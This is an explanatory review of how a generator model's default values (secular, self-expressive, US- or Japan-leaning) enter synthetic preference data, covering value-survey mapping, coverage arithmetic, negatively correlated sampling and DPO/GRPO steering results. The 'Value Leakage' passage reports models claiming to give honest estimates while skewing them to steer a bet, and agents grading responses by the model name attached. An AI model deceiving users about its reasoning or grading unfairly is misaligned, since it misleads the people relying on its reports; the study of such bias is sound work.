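# Generator value bias in synthetic preference data for pluralistic alignment

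## How synthetic preference data is made and where the generator's values can enter

Developers commonly finish training a language model with examples of what a good response looks like. Many of these examples are preference triplets, each made up of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response. Early on, people chose the preferred response and often wrote the prompts too. Increasingly, other language models write the text of the triplets, and sometimes they also choose the preferred response. Triplets that a model wrote at least partly are called synthetic preference data, and the model that wrote them is the generator.

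A generator has default values, meaning that it expresses some value positions and not others even when the prompt doesn't call for either. Most published measurements show a lean towards secular and individualist positions, though the evidence for the secular lean is weaker. Whether the trained model picks up these defaults from the generated text matters a good deal to a developer who wants that model to serve people with different values.

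### Why developers want data with many values in it

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply affirms the user's faith as a source of strength. Another leaves religion out and reminds the user that healing takes time. Neither reply is wrong, and people differ in which they prefer.

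Pluralistic alignment means training models to serve people with different values rather than one average person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. An Overton-pluralistic model would cover the whole range of reasonable answers, so its reply to the bereaved user might mention both faith and time. A steerably pluralistic model would give the religious reply when told that the user is religious. A distributionally pluralistic model would give the religious reply about as often as people in a given population would. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues criticize standard training for fitting the average preference and treating disagreement as noise.

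In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated 1,761 prompt-response pairs on qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness, and raters disagreed in about 85% of cases. The figure is high partly because any difference on a five-point scale counted as disagreement and all the prompts concerned gender. But the disagreement also affected model behaviour. Models that the researchers tuned on the ratings of liberal, White or female participants scored 3 to 5 percentage points better on emotional awareness or toxicity than models tuned on the ratings of conservative, Black or male participants.

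A developer also has to specify whose preferences count. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show why with a small calculation in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size prefer the religious reply. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall 50:50 split.

### Why they turn to models for it

Human preference data has large gaps. Zhang and colleagues describe *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) as the most diverse open dataset before their own. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a crowdwork site with an uneven worker pool, and surveyed them about their backgrounds and values. Most then talked with language models, 21 in all, on topics they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1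 to 100.

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but 42% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, and 48% lived there. Nine were born in India and four in China, and no participant reported living in either country. Everyone spoke English. Some of this was a choice, because Prolific offered census-matched samples only for the United States and the United Kingdom. The pool of available workers was also limited, and every eligible worker on the site's African list lived in South Africa. Earlier datasets were narrower still. Of the five that Kirk and colleagues use for comparison, two drew their main contributors entirely from the United States and one entirely from the United Kingdom.

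Recruiting participants for PRISM cost about £14,850, or about £10 per participant, which is not prohibitive. Time seems to have been a bigger problem. Ethics approval, interface design and manual annotation took so long that newer models overtook the ones being studied. Kirk and colleagues say that the expense and inconvenience of human research make it attractive to simulate the answers instead.

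*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), which turns survey answers into triplets, divides the problem into reach (getting value data from many countries) and usability (getting it in a natural form that suits training). A generator helps with usability because it can write hundreds of thousands of realistic exchanges. It is less clear that a generator helps with reach, since it can write in the voice of a Zimbabwean farmer even if nobody has surveyed one. For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani do not treat a synthetic persona as equivalent to a measured population.

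### From a message to a triplet

Suppose a developer wants triplets about grief, and has a generator do all the work. The generator's values can enter at four points.

Making synthetic preference data begins with writing a scenario, which includes the user's message and the situation behind it. A scenario about "loss" could involve the death of a father, a miscarriage or the end of a career, and this choice affects which values can shape the reply. A religious reply fits more naturally when a mourner asks about the prayers at a memorial than when they ask how to tell an employer. Among human writers, background affects the choice of topic. In PRISM, participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. A generator trained mostly on text from one part of the world may well favor some topics over others in a similar way.

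A persona prompt then instructs the generator to answer as, or for, a person with stated characteristics, such as a 60-year-old Catholic widow in Recife. The developer supplies a few facts and the generator fills in the rest from its own associations. Kirk and colleagues saw a small example of this when they used GPT-4 to sort participants' descriptions of their own ethnicity, and it classified "american" as "white". A generator could easily give the widow beliefs in the same way. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes of this kind can oversimplify the people they are meant to represent.

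The generator next writes the candidate set, the responses from which a person or model will choose. Developers usually sample these independently, so if the generator rarely writes the religious reply unprompted, all four candidates will tend to be secular. Such sets lower value coverage, the share of candidate sets with at least one response that expresses a given value. A religious judge who sees four secular replies will still pick one, perhaps the warmest, and the data will record a preference for warmth. Using human judges therefore does not remove the problem. PRISM's participants wrote their own messages and gave their own scores, but every response came from a model that developers had already tuned towards particular norms.

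The last step is the label, which marks one response as preferred. A person can supply it, or a model can supply it by following a written rubric. If a model does, its defaults may determine the choice between faith and time even when both replies are available. Survey grounding, the method behind PLURAL, takes the preference from a real respondent's recorded answers.

A developer can correct skewed labels by having new judges relabel the same pairs, but relabeling can't add the missing religious reply. A narrow range of scenarios is probably the hardest fault to notice, because each triplet looks complete on its own.

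### How training uses the triplets

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the preferred response and does not use the dispreferred one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of the preferred response more probable, given the prompt and the words before it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in the paper of that name, uses both responses. It gives each response $y$ a score:

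$$s(y)=\beta\,\bigl(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr)$$

Training then minimises a loss $L$ that depends on the gap between the two scores in each triplet:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{triplets}}\log\sigma\bigl(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\bigr)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one.
- $N$ is the number of triplets in the dataset, and the sum runs over all of them.
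- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ under the model in training, whose parameters are $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the one that SFT produced.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. A larger $\beta$ keeps it closer.

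The score $s(y)$ rises as the response becomes more probable than it was under the reference model. The loss falls as the preferred response's score increases relative to the other's. For a triplet that prefers the religious reply, both scores start at zero because the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training makes the religious reply four times as probable as before and the secular one half as probable, then with $\beta=0.1$ the loss drops to about 0.59. Triplets that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most weight in each update.

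DPO trains a model mainly on the contrast between the two responses, because only the difference between their scores enters the loss. If both responses are secular but differ in length, the model will learn something about length. SFT instead trains the model to imitate everything in the preferred response, including a secular outlook that nobody chose.

DPO also combines all the judges' preferences unless the prompt identifies the judges. Suppose 70% of them prefer the religious reply to an identical message. For that pair alone, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\cdot)$ equals 0.7. With $\beta=0.1$, reaching that point multiplies the odds of the religious reply over the secular one by $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or roughly 4,800. A real training run may stop well short of this, but a 70:30 split among people could in principle produce a model that almost always chooses the religious reply over the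 secular one.

### Locating a model's values on a map of countries

Most attempts to measure defaults borrow from social science. The World Values Survey has questioned national samples about religion, family, politics and work since the early 1980s, and the European Values Study does the same in Europe. The two coordinated their latest completed round, and the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, the archive that processes the European data, holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Researchers call the merged data the Integrated Values Survey, a name also used for a longer series that covers 115 countries and territories, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022*. Some of the answers are getting old, since interviewers finished in the United States in May 2017 and in Nigeria in January 2018. The World Values Survey began its next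 wave in January 2024, and fieldwork for the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* started in December 2025.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that much of the variation in values between countries lies along two axes, now called the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. The first, from traditional to secular-rational values, mainly measures how large a role religious doctrine plays. The second, from survival to self-expression values, contrasts economic and physical security with individual autonomy. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the general drift of countries towards secular and self-expression values as "emancipatory moral progression", a phrase that people with traditional values might well reject.

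Ten survey items determine a country's position on two cultural dimensions. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the answers that mark each pole. Respondents lean toward the traditional pole if they consider God very important, put obedience and faith before independence, think abortion is never justifiable, have national pride, or respect authority. They lean toward the survival pole if they put security first, are not very happy, think homosexuality is never justifiable, decline to sign petitions, or are wary of other people. Factor analysis, a statistical method for compressing correlated answers, reduces the ten items to two scores. A country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores, as *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

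Researchers place a model on this map by asking it the same ten questions and running its answers through the same calculation. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) did this with five of OpenAI's GPT models. They told each model to answer as an average human being and varied the wording for all but the oldest. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models fell on the self-expression side, but they were spread out along the secular axis.

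Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models, many of them small, from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be given a position. The other ten were all self-expressive, but four fell in the traditional half. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan. So the individualist lean looks solid on these questions, but the secular lean does not. A single model's exact coordinates are also not very reliable.

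A model's point is also based on only a few rewordings of a prompt, whereas a country's is based on answers from a thousand or more people who disagree with one another. Tao and colleagues caution that survey answers may not predict what a model writes in everyday use, so a model's point may not predict how it replies to a grieving user.

### Three claims to keep apart

Measurements like these are evidence about whether generators have skewed defaults. They do not establish that the data carries the skew, or that a model trained on the data acquires it.

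A generator that leans towards secular consolation can still write the religious reply when a prompt or a respondent's survey answers call for it. Finding out whether it did requires counting how many candidate sets contain a religious reply and how often the label favours it. A skewed dataset may also have little effect on the trained model. If every pair sets one secular reply against another, DPO has almost no contrast to learn from on that axis, and the model more or less keeps whatever leaning it had. Any claim about the trained model therefore needs measurements from before and after training, because a model that is secular after training may have been just as secular before it.

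Researchers have drawn three different conclusions about synthetic preference data. Some conclude that it reproduces the generator's default values. Others conclude that better sampling can draw out values the generator does not show by default, or that survey answers can supply the values while the model only writes the text. They disagree about whether prompts actually change a generator's values, whether differences in the data survive training, whether repeated training on generated data narrows the range of values, and how much a check against surveys can show.

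## The view that generated data repeats the generator's own values

On this view, synthetic preference data adds no value diversity because a generator writes replies that express its default values unless something steers it toward other values. Judges cannot add an outlook that is missing from the candidate replies, and mixing in replies from other generators helps little if their defaults are similar.

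The strength of the argument depends on how widely models share the same defaults in ordinary conversation and how rarely other values appear in a sample. The study that started the discussion did not measure either of these, but researchers now have.

### GPT-3 and the American accent

Johnson, Panai and colleagues got early access to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2021. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), they asked it to summarise texts with an obvious value position, preferably one at odds with majority opinion in the United States. A summary should keep the point of the original, so any change in values ought to stand out. The texts included Australia's firearms law, a passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*, Angela Merkel's 2015 defence of admitting Syrian refugees, and an official French report on secularism.

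Some summaries reversed the original's position. The Australian law treats gun ownership as a privilege that depends on public safety, but one summary warned of confiscation and the end of self-defence, and urged Australians to lobby against the bill. A summary of Merkel's speech called for limits on immigration. Johnson and colleagues compared the summaries with answers from the World Values Survey and concluded that the values had often shifted towards dominant American ones. They attributed the shift to the training text, more than 93% of which was in English.

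The 2022 paper mostly described outputs without counting them. Rebecca Johnson, its lead author, later went back to the raw data for a doctoral thesis, and Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, reports how many summaries kept the values of the original:

| Source text | Summaries | Kept the original values |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 6 | 4 |
| De Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 |
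| Merkel on refugees | 20 | 5 |
| French report on secularism | 12 | 1 |
| UN convention on discrimination against women | 8 | 7 |

Only one of the six firearms summaries turned the law into an argument for gun rights. The last row contradicts the 2022 paper, which described the summaries of the UN convention as leaning against abortion. Johnson calls the examples illustrative and does not claim they are statistically representative.

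Even where the values clearly changed, it's often doubtful that they became American. One French output described de Beauvoir's passage as a call to rape, which looks more like a misreading than an expression of different values. In the Merkel case, one survey figure offered as evidence of American values is that 32% of respondents thought immigration raises unemployment, but that is a minority view in the United States too. GPT-3 also failed to preserve the values in a speech by Malcolm X, who was American. The researchers chose texts they expected to cause conflict and then judged the summaries themselves.

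The study is best read as history. It raised the right question, but about a model that had received very little of the later training that makes a chatbot and that no longer exists in that form. The model's "American" values, such as gun rights and closed borders, were also rather different from the secular, self-expressive outlook that researchers find now.

Later work has studied the same question with better methods. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a standard questionnaire based on social psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions. Most of the models scored closest to the United States when the prompt named no culture. This is firmer evidence of a shared default, but it still comes from questionnaire items, which nobody uses to build preference data.

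### What people chose and what 21 models wrote

The best evidence comes from the work by Zhang and colleagues that included the example of the grieving user. They compared people and models on the same everyday requests, such as writing help or travel recommendations.

They began with 60 prompts. For each one, they used a model to generate three replies and curated them by hand, so that two replies took opposite ends of a value dimension and the third was balanced. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. The rest concerned individual versus collective values, or progressive versus traditional gender roles. Professional translators translated the prompts and replies into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

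The polling company YouGov then recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw a random 20 of the prompts. For each prompt, they picked a favourite from the three curated replies and the default reply of the model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. A person's position on each axis was the average of these scores, and the main analysis left out choices of the default reply.

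In every country, including the United States, most people were near the balanced middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants.

Zhang and colleagues next had 21 models write their own answers to the same prompts. A judge built on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced reply that people had seen and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0. On the curated replies, the judge matched the known correct labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension. The researchers averaged each model's scores over all the prompts and repeated the process 20 times per model.

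In English, nearly all of these averages fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. Zhang and colleagues use the term algorithmic monoculture for this pattern, in which different companies' models give answers that express the same values. They calculated that the models' answers matched 41% of human preference scores.

Zhang and colleagues got the 41% by taking the lowest score that any model reached on each axis and counting the people who scored at or above both. This overstates the match, because a person far more secular than every model would still count as matched. But most people sit near the middle, so many of the unmatched 59% may have missed a cutoff by only a little.

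The comparison has another weakness. The judge recorded only which side of the balanced reply an answer fell on, not how far from it, so a mildly secular answer scored the same as a fervently secular one. The scores may therefore overstate how extreme the models are. This hardly matters for the argument about recycled values, because a mild but constant lean still leaves out the traditional reply.

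The spread among people is also partly noise. About 14 of the 20 prompts each participant saw concerned the two main dimensions, or roughly seven per axis if the prompts divide evenly. Someone who picked among the three curated replies at random would land 0.2 or more from the centre about a quarter of the time, so the study probably overstates how much individuals differ. Its findings about averages are more reliable. People overall chose traditional replies about as often as secular ones, while the models almost never came out traditional on average.

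### How often a traditional reply turns up

A model whose replies are secular on average could still write an occasional traditional one, which might be enough for preference data. Value coverage, meaning the range of values the replies express, therefore matters more to a developer than the average.

Zhang and colleagues examined sets of four replies, which is usually the most that a judge sees. Averaged over the models, 15% of the sets contained a reply expressing traditional values and 30% contained one expressing survival values.

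Raising the temperature, a setting that gives unlikely words a better chance of being chosen, does not reliably increase coverage. The 15% and 30% figures already come from a temperature of 1, which is fairly high. The researchers also tried 0 and 0.5, and coverage did not rise steadily with temperature. A possible explanation is that a model can say the same thing in many ways. Choosing at random between "healing takes time" and "be patient with yourself" changes the wording of the consolation, but both versions are secular.

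Another remedy is to draw more replies. How many would it take? If each draw has the same independent chance $p$ of being traditional, the coverage of a set of $n$ draws is

$$c_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Since four draws give 15% coverage, the chance per draw is $p = 1-0.85^{1/4}$, or about 4%. Reaching 60% coverage therefore takes at least $\ln 0.4/\ln 0.96$ draws, which rounds up to 23. The same researchers reached 60% with only four replies by negatively correlated sampling, in which a model writes the candidates together so that they differ. For survival values, the chance per draw is about 8.5%, and 60% coverage takes 11 draws.

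These numbers are rough because 15% is an average over many prompts and models, and the chance surely differs between them. A question about a funeral is more likely to get a traditional reply than one about a packing list. This variation makes 23 a minimum, because extra draws add little for prompts that already produce traditional replies easily or for prompts that almost never do. If half of the prompts had no chance of a traditional reply, coverage would stop at 50% however many replies the developer drew.

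No judge will read 23 replies to every prompt. A developer could sample 23 replies and have a model pick four varied ones, but someone would have to specify which kinds of variety count.

A judge who wants the traditional reply can choose it in about 15% of ordinary sets of four. Zhang and colleagues compare the other 85% to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. Developers cannot record a preference for a reply that never appears among the candidates, no matter how many judges they hire or how representative those judges are.

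This is the strongest part of the case because it needs no assumption about what happens inside the generator. But it applies only to what models write by default. Models also wrote the traditional replies that people chose in the survey, and those replies were in the set because researchers knew to look for them.

### Generators built for another public

A developer who wants data that is less American might use a generator from another country. India is a good test because several groups there have built models for Indian users.

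Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models made for India with six general ones, including GPT-4o. They first placed all twelve on the Inglehart-Welzel map. When asked plain English questions, every Indian model landed farther from India than the United States does. On this measure, an average American would represent Indian values better than any of the models made for India.

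They then took 94 questions from international opinion polls on which Indians and Americans differ, and measured which public each model's answers resembled more:

$$\text{tilt}=\frac{\text{Sim}(\text{model},\text{India})-\text{Sim}(\text{model},\text{US})}{1-\text{Sim}(\text{India},\text{US})}$$

Sim is the similarity between two sets of answer percentages, calculated as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It equals 1 when the two sets are identical. The tilt runs from $-1$ (fully American) to $+1$ (fully Indian). GPT-4o was left out because the calculation needs a model's raw scores for each answer, which OpenAI does not supply.

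No model had a statistically significant tilt towards India. Sarvam-M, the Indian model that had come closest to India on the map, scored $-0.22$, further towards the United States than Mistral-3.1-24B, the French model its developers built it from. Questions and instructions in Hindi moved the Indian models' scores by only 0.06 on average.

When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 17% of Indians and 63% of Americans answered "very bad". Sarvam-M assigned that answer a probability of 98%, which is closer to the American share than to the Indian one but also far above it. Part of what Agarwal and colleagues measure as an American tilt may therefore be a level of certainty that no real population has. That certainty would also be a problem for a developer who wants varied data.

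The study is a limited guide to generators in general. Most of the Indian models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and several are adaptations of Western models. The result may therefore be better evidence about cheap adaptation than about models trained from the start on Indian text. Agarwal and colleagues attribute much of the result to a shortage of such text. But adaptation is what many regional developers can afford, and if they use synthetic data from a Western model, the same defaults can enter through the data as well as the base model.

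The effect also appeared in people's own writing. The researchers asked 115 Indian participants to write short pieces on subjects such as a favourite festival or food, most of them with suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models' suggestions introduced Westernised or exoticised phrasing.

### Values in answers about giraffes

A generator's values can affect text with no obvious connection to values. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a model to estimate something obscure, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet that sends money to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Other runs swap the two causes. The threshold is the model's median estimate from runs without the bet, so if a model ignored the bet, the money would go to the good cause half the time.

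Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a figure that crossed the threshold about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. The Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were giving an honest figure while revising it until it crossed the threshold.

Two of the other experiments are closer to the work of a generator. In the first, a user asked the model to choose at random between two leisure activities. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models tended to choose the activities they had rated higher in a separate conversation. A developer who tells a generator to vary its scenarios at random relies on its ability to choose randomly. In the second, coding agents graded a file of responses that all came from one model but carried the names of several. The agents gave higher marks to responses that carried the name of a more capable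 model. Models that label preference triplets do similar grading.

The values that Betley and colleagues studied were a liking for morally good outcomes, for the model's own maker and for certain pastimes, none of which involves religion or the family. Many of the effects were small, and some of the tasks were artificial. It also isn't always clear which value caused the bias. In the giraffe task, the bias was at or near its strongest when the only thing at stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked. The experiments therefore don't show that secular values carry over into generated data, though they make it harder to assume that a neutral instruction produces neutral text.

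The researchers found the bias only by comparing many answers to prompts that differed in one respect, so a developer reading a synthetic dataset one triplet at a time would probably miss it.

### Is the lean really Western?

Several findings conflict with the view that every model shows the same Western values in every setting. One is that the language of the prompt affects the replies. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned the same way as in English, but less strongly. In Hindi, some models' replies moved towards traditional and survival values.

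This fits poorly with the tiny effect of Hindi in the Indian study. Zhang and colleagues used everyday requests and a different set of models, while the Indian study used opinion polls, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. Changing the language does not always help with everyday requests, either. The Jakarta Post's *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (2026), an opinion piece by a scholar of Indonesia, describes a man who asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a family dispute. It advised him, in perfect Indonesian, to put his own preferences first and to consider cutting off relatives who ignored his boundaries. This is one anecdote, though the scholar saw a similar pattern in three chatbots' answers about education.

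In any case, preference datasets are still overwhelmingly in English, so whatever variety exists in Hindi mostly stays out of them.

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked eight models 1,320 cultural questions in each of 24 languages. The models had to choose which place to answer about when asked, for example, what values shape family life. They mostly picked a country where people speak the language of the question. Outside those countries, Japan came up most often, with about 13,300 mentions against 9,500 for the United States, and it led or tied for the lead in six of the eight models. In English, Japan received nearly as many mentions as all the English-speaking countries together.

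The study counts which countries models name and does not measure the values in the answers. A model can set a story in Kyoto and still give the characters a Californian outlook. The finding is evidence about the choice of scenarios more than about the replies, and it doesn't contradict the secular and self-expressive lean that Zhang and colleagues found.

Johnson and colleagues had pointed to the huge body of text from which a model first learns as the source of its defaults. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues saw the first clear signs of the national preference only after supervised fine-tuning. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Por que ChatGPT, Claude e outras IAs são obcecadas com o Japão?* (2026) reports that they compared successive versions of one model, OLMo. The version trained only on the initial text spread its answers fairly evenly over countries. Fine-tuning concentrated them sharply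 on the United States and Japan, and the alignment training that followed reduced this concentration but did not eliminate it.

*Location Not Found* (2026) also lends support to this view. It compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning consistently strengthened the tendency to default to the United States. Larger models showed this tendency more strongly. Tuning also made the treatment of other places somewhat more even, because tuned models list more answers to each question.

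If fine-tuning narrows a model's defaults, the examples used for it are a likely cause, and other models write more and more of those examples. The narrowing could then come from models passing on their own values, as the recycling argument holds, but neither study traces it to model-written examples. Examples written by people from a few countries could have the same effect.

"Western" is therefore a poor name for what models have in common, but the argument about recycled values requires only that generators share a narrow set of defaults. A shared preference for Japan is as narrow as one for the United States, and a developer who screened synthetic scenarios only for too many American settings would miss the preference for Japan.

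## The view that better sampling can draw out values the model does not show by default

Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned about many value systems but don't express most of them by default. On this view, the problem is how developers sample candidate replies. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build alignment data, makes the general point that training can only act on sampled responses.

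The traditional replies in the human survey support the claim that the model knows about values it does not show by default. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote these replies when the researchers asked for different perspectives on a named value dimension, although its default replies were mostly secular or self-expressive.

But a developer with thousands of prompts can't name a dimension and pick replies by hand for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a sampling method that brings out other values without anyone having to list them.

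### Writing the candidates together

In ordinary sampling, the model generates each reply independently. Negatively correlated sampling makes a reply less likely when the set contains a similar one. Similar ideas exist in statistics, for choosing varied subsets, and in voting theory, for electing committees that represent several groups.

Zhang and colleagues do this by instructing one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and to put a marker before each. The model writes all four in a single output, and because it bases each word on everything before it, the second reply depends on the first. If the first tells the mourner that healing takes time, the instruction makes a second reply of the same kind less likely. The developer splits the output at the markers and shows the four replies to a judge as usual.

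This sampling method raised average coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%, on the everyday prompts from the human survey. The prompt mentions neither religion nor security. Coverage of secular-rational and self-expression values did not fall.

The size of the change is easier to see reply by reply. Let $q_i$ be the chance that reply $i$ is traditional when none of the earlier ones was. The coverage of a set of four is then

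$$c = 1-(1-q_1)(1-q_2)(1-q_3)(1-q_4)$$

With ordinary sampling, every $q_i$ is about 4%. If the four chances are equal, 60% coverage requires each to be about 20%, five times as high. Some of this increase may come from the words "diverse values", which could make even the first reply less typical, and some from the model making each later reply differ from the ones before it. The coverage figures do not separate these two effects. Even at 60% coverage, 40% of the sets contain no traditional reply.

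Having a model write several replies together may matter more than asking it for originality. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor on 15 models, drawing each reply separately. One rewording told the model to work out what most models would write and then do something else. The wording of the replies became more varied, and under the strongest rewordings the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable replies to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 at most, which was not statistically significant. The study tested metaphors rather than values, but a developer trying to draw out more varied values could easily mistake new wording for new content.

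Another option is to change the language of the prompt. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) found that prompts in several languages produced more varied answers than the same cultural personas in a single language. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar method for preference data, though they have not tested it. Since some models give more traditional replies in Hindi, a developer could generate replies in Hindi and translate them into English.

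### What models learned from each kind of candidate set

Coverage is only useful if training can pick up the values in the data. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the opening messages from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and paired them with three kinds of candidate set:

- replies that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote independently at temperature 1
- PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models
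- replies that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote together, with the prompt for diverse values

A judge built on GPT-4o then compared the replies in each set two at a time on how well they expressed a target value, such as traditional values. The reply with the best total became the preferred response. The researchers repeated this for all four poles of the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

They used the resulting data to steer two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. For prompt-steering, which involves no training, they put ten prompts with their preferred replies before each new message. The other methods included SFT on the preferred replies and DPO, which started from the SFT model and paired the preferred reply with each of the other three replies.

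The fourth method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning. The model in training writes a group of responses to a prompt, here four, and each receives a reward $r_i$. In this experiment, the reward depended on whether the judge thought the response expressed the target value better than a random reply from the candidate set. GRPO then calculates how each response did relative to its group:

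$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here sd is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. GRPO also started from the SFT model.

The result is a win rate, the percentage of test prompts on which the same judge found that the steered model expressed the target value better than the original model did. A win rate of 50% means no change. These are the win rates for the smaller Llama:

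| Target value | Method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, written together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | Prompt-steering | 50.3 | 50.2 | 53.8 |
| | SFT | 51.3 | 49.9 | 57.0 |
| | DPO | 52.8 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| | GRPO | 51.9 | 49.9 | 64.4 |
| Traditional | Prompt-steering | 49.0 | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| | SFT | 49.5 | 56.3 | 69.6 |
| | DPO | 48.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| | GRPO | 51.2 | 58.3 | 82.7 |
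| Self-expression | Prompt-steering | 60.9 | 54.5 | 77.0 |
| | SFT | 56.8 | 52.3 | 77.1 |
| | DPO | 67.6 | 63.2 | 95.8 |
| | GRPO | 57.0 | 53.8 | 87.7 |
| Survival | Prompt-steering | 40.1 | 49.4 | 42.8 |
| | SFT | 46.9 | 61.4 | 73.9 |
| | DPO | 50.9 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| | GRPO | 49.2 | 65.0 | 79.6 |

DPO on independent replies from one model did not move the smaller Llama towards traditional values at all, whereas DPO on replies written together reached a win rate of 81%. The larger Llama reached 82% with replies written together, against 53% with PRISM's original replies. Replies written together gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was prompt-steering the smaller Llama towards survival values, which pushed it slightly the other way.

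Near-identical candidates would explain the failures with independent replies. When the judge detected no difference, it returned a tie, and the researchers broke ties arbitrarily. Many of the "preferred" labels were therefore probably close to random, and neither SFT nor DPO can learn a value from random labels. This also explains why even secular-rational steering improved, since the judge could not meaningfully rank four equally secular replies either.

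Zhang and colleagues summarise the fine-tuning results as a rise in win rates from near chance to about 70–90%, which is a little generous. The new win rates for secular-rational values were only 55–70%, perhaps because the original models were already secular. PRISM's original replies did better than chance for survival values.

The GRPO results need more caution than the DPO results. Models trained on ordinary candidate sets often collapsed into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything. The researchers therefore strengthened the penalty for drifting in only some settings, which also kept those models closer to where they started. The fairest GRPO comparison is for traditional values with the two single-model datasets, where the penalties were equal. In that comparison, the smaller Llama went from 51% to 83%, so the main finding still holds.

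A win rate also measures how often replies became more traditional, not by how much. A model that added one respectful mention of family to every answer could score very well. The same GPT-4o judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn the judge's idea of traditional values. On 120 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge matched their labels 86% of the time for the traditional axis and 78% for the survival axis. Zhang and colleagues point out that a consistent judge is enough to compare the datasets, which seems right. They call their positive result "comparatively weaker" than the negative one because they tested it only on the Inglehart-Welzel values.

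### Why more generators may not help much

Many developers would look for variety by mixing replies from several companies' models, and PLURAL, for example, spreads its writing over three generators. Suppose a candidate set contains one reply from each of $n$ generators, and generator $i$ writes a traditional reply with chance $p_i$. If the draws are independent, coverage is

$$c = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

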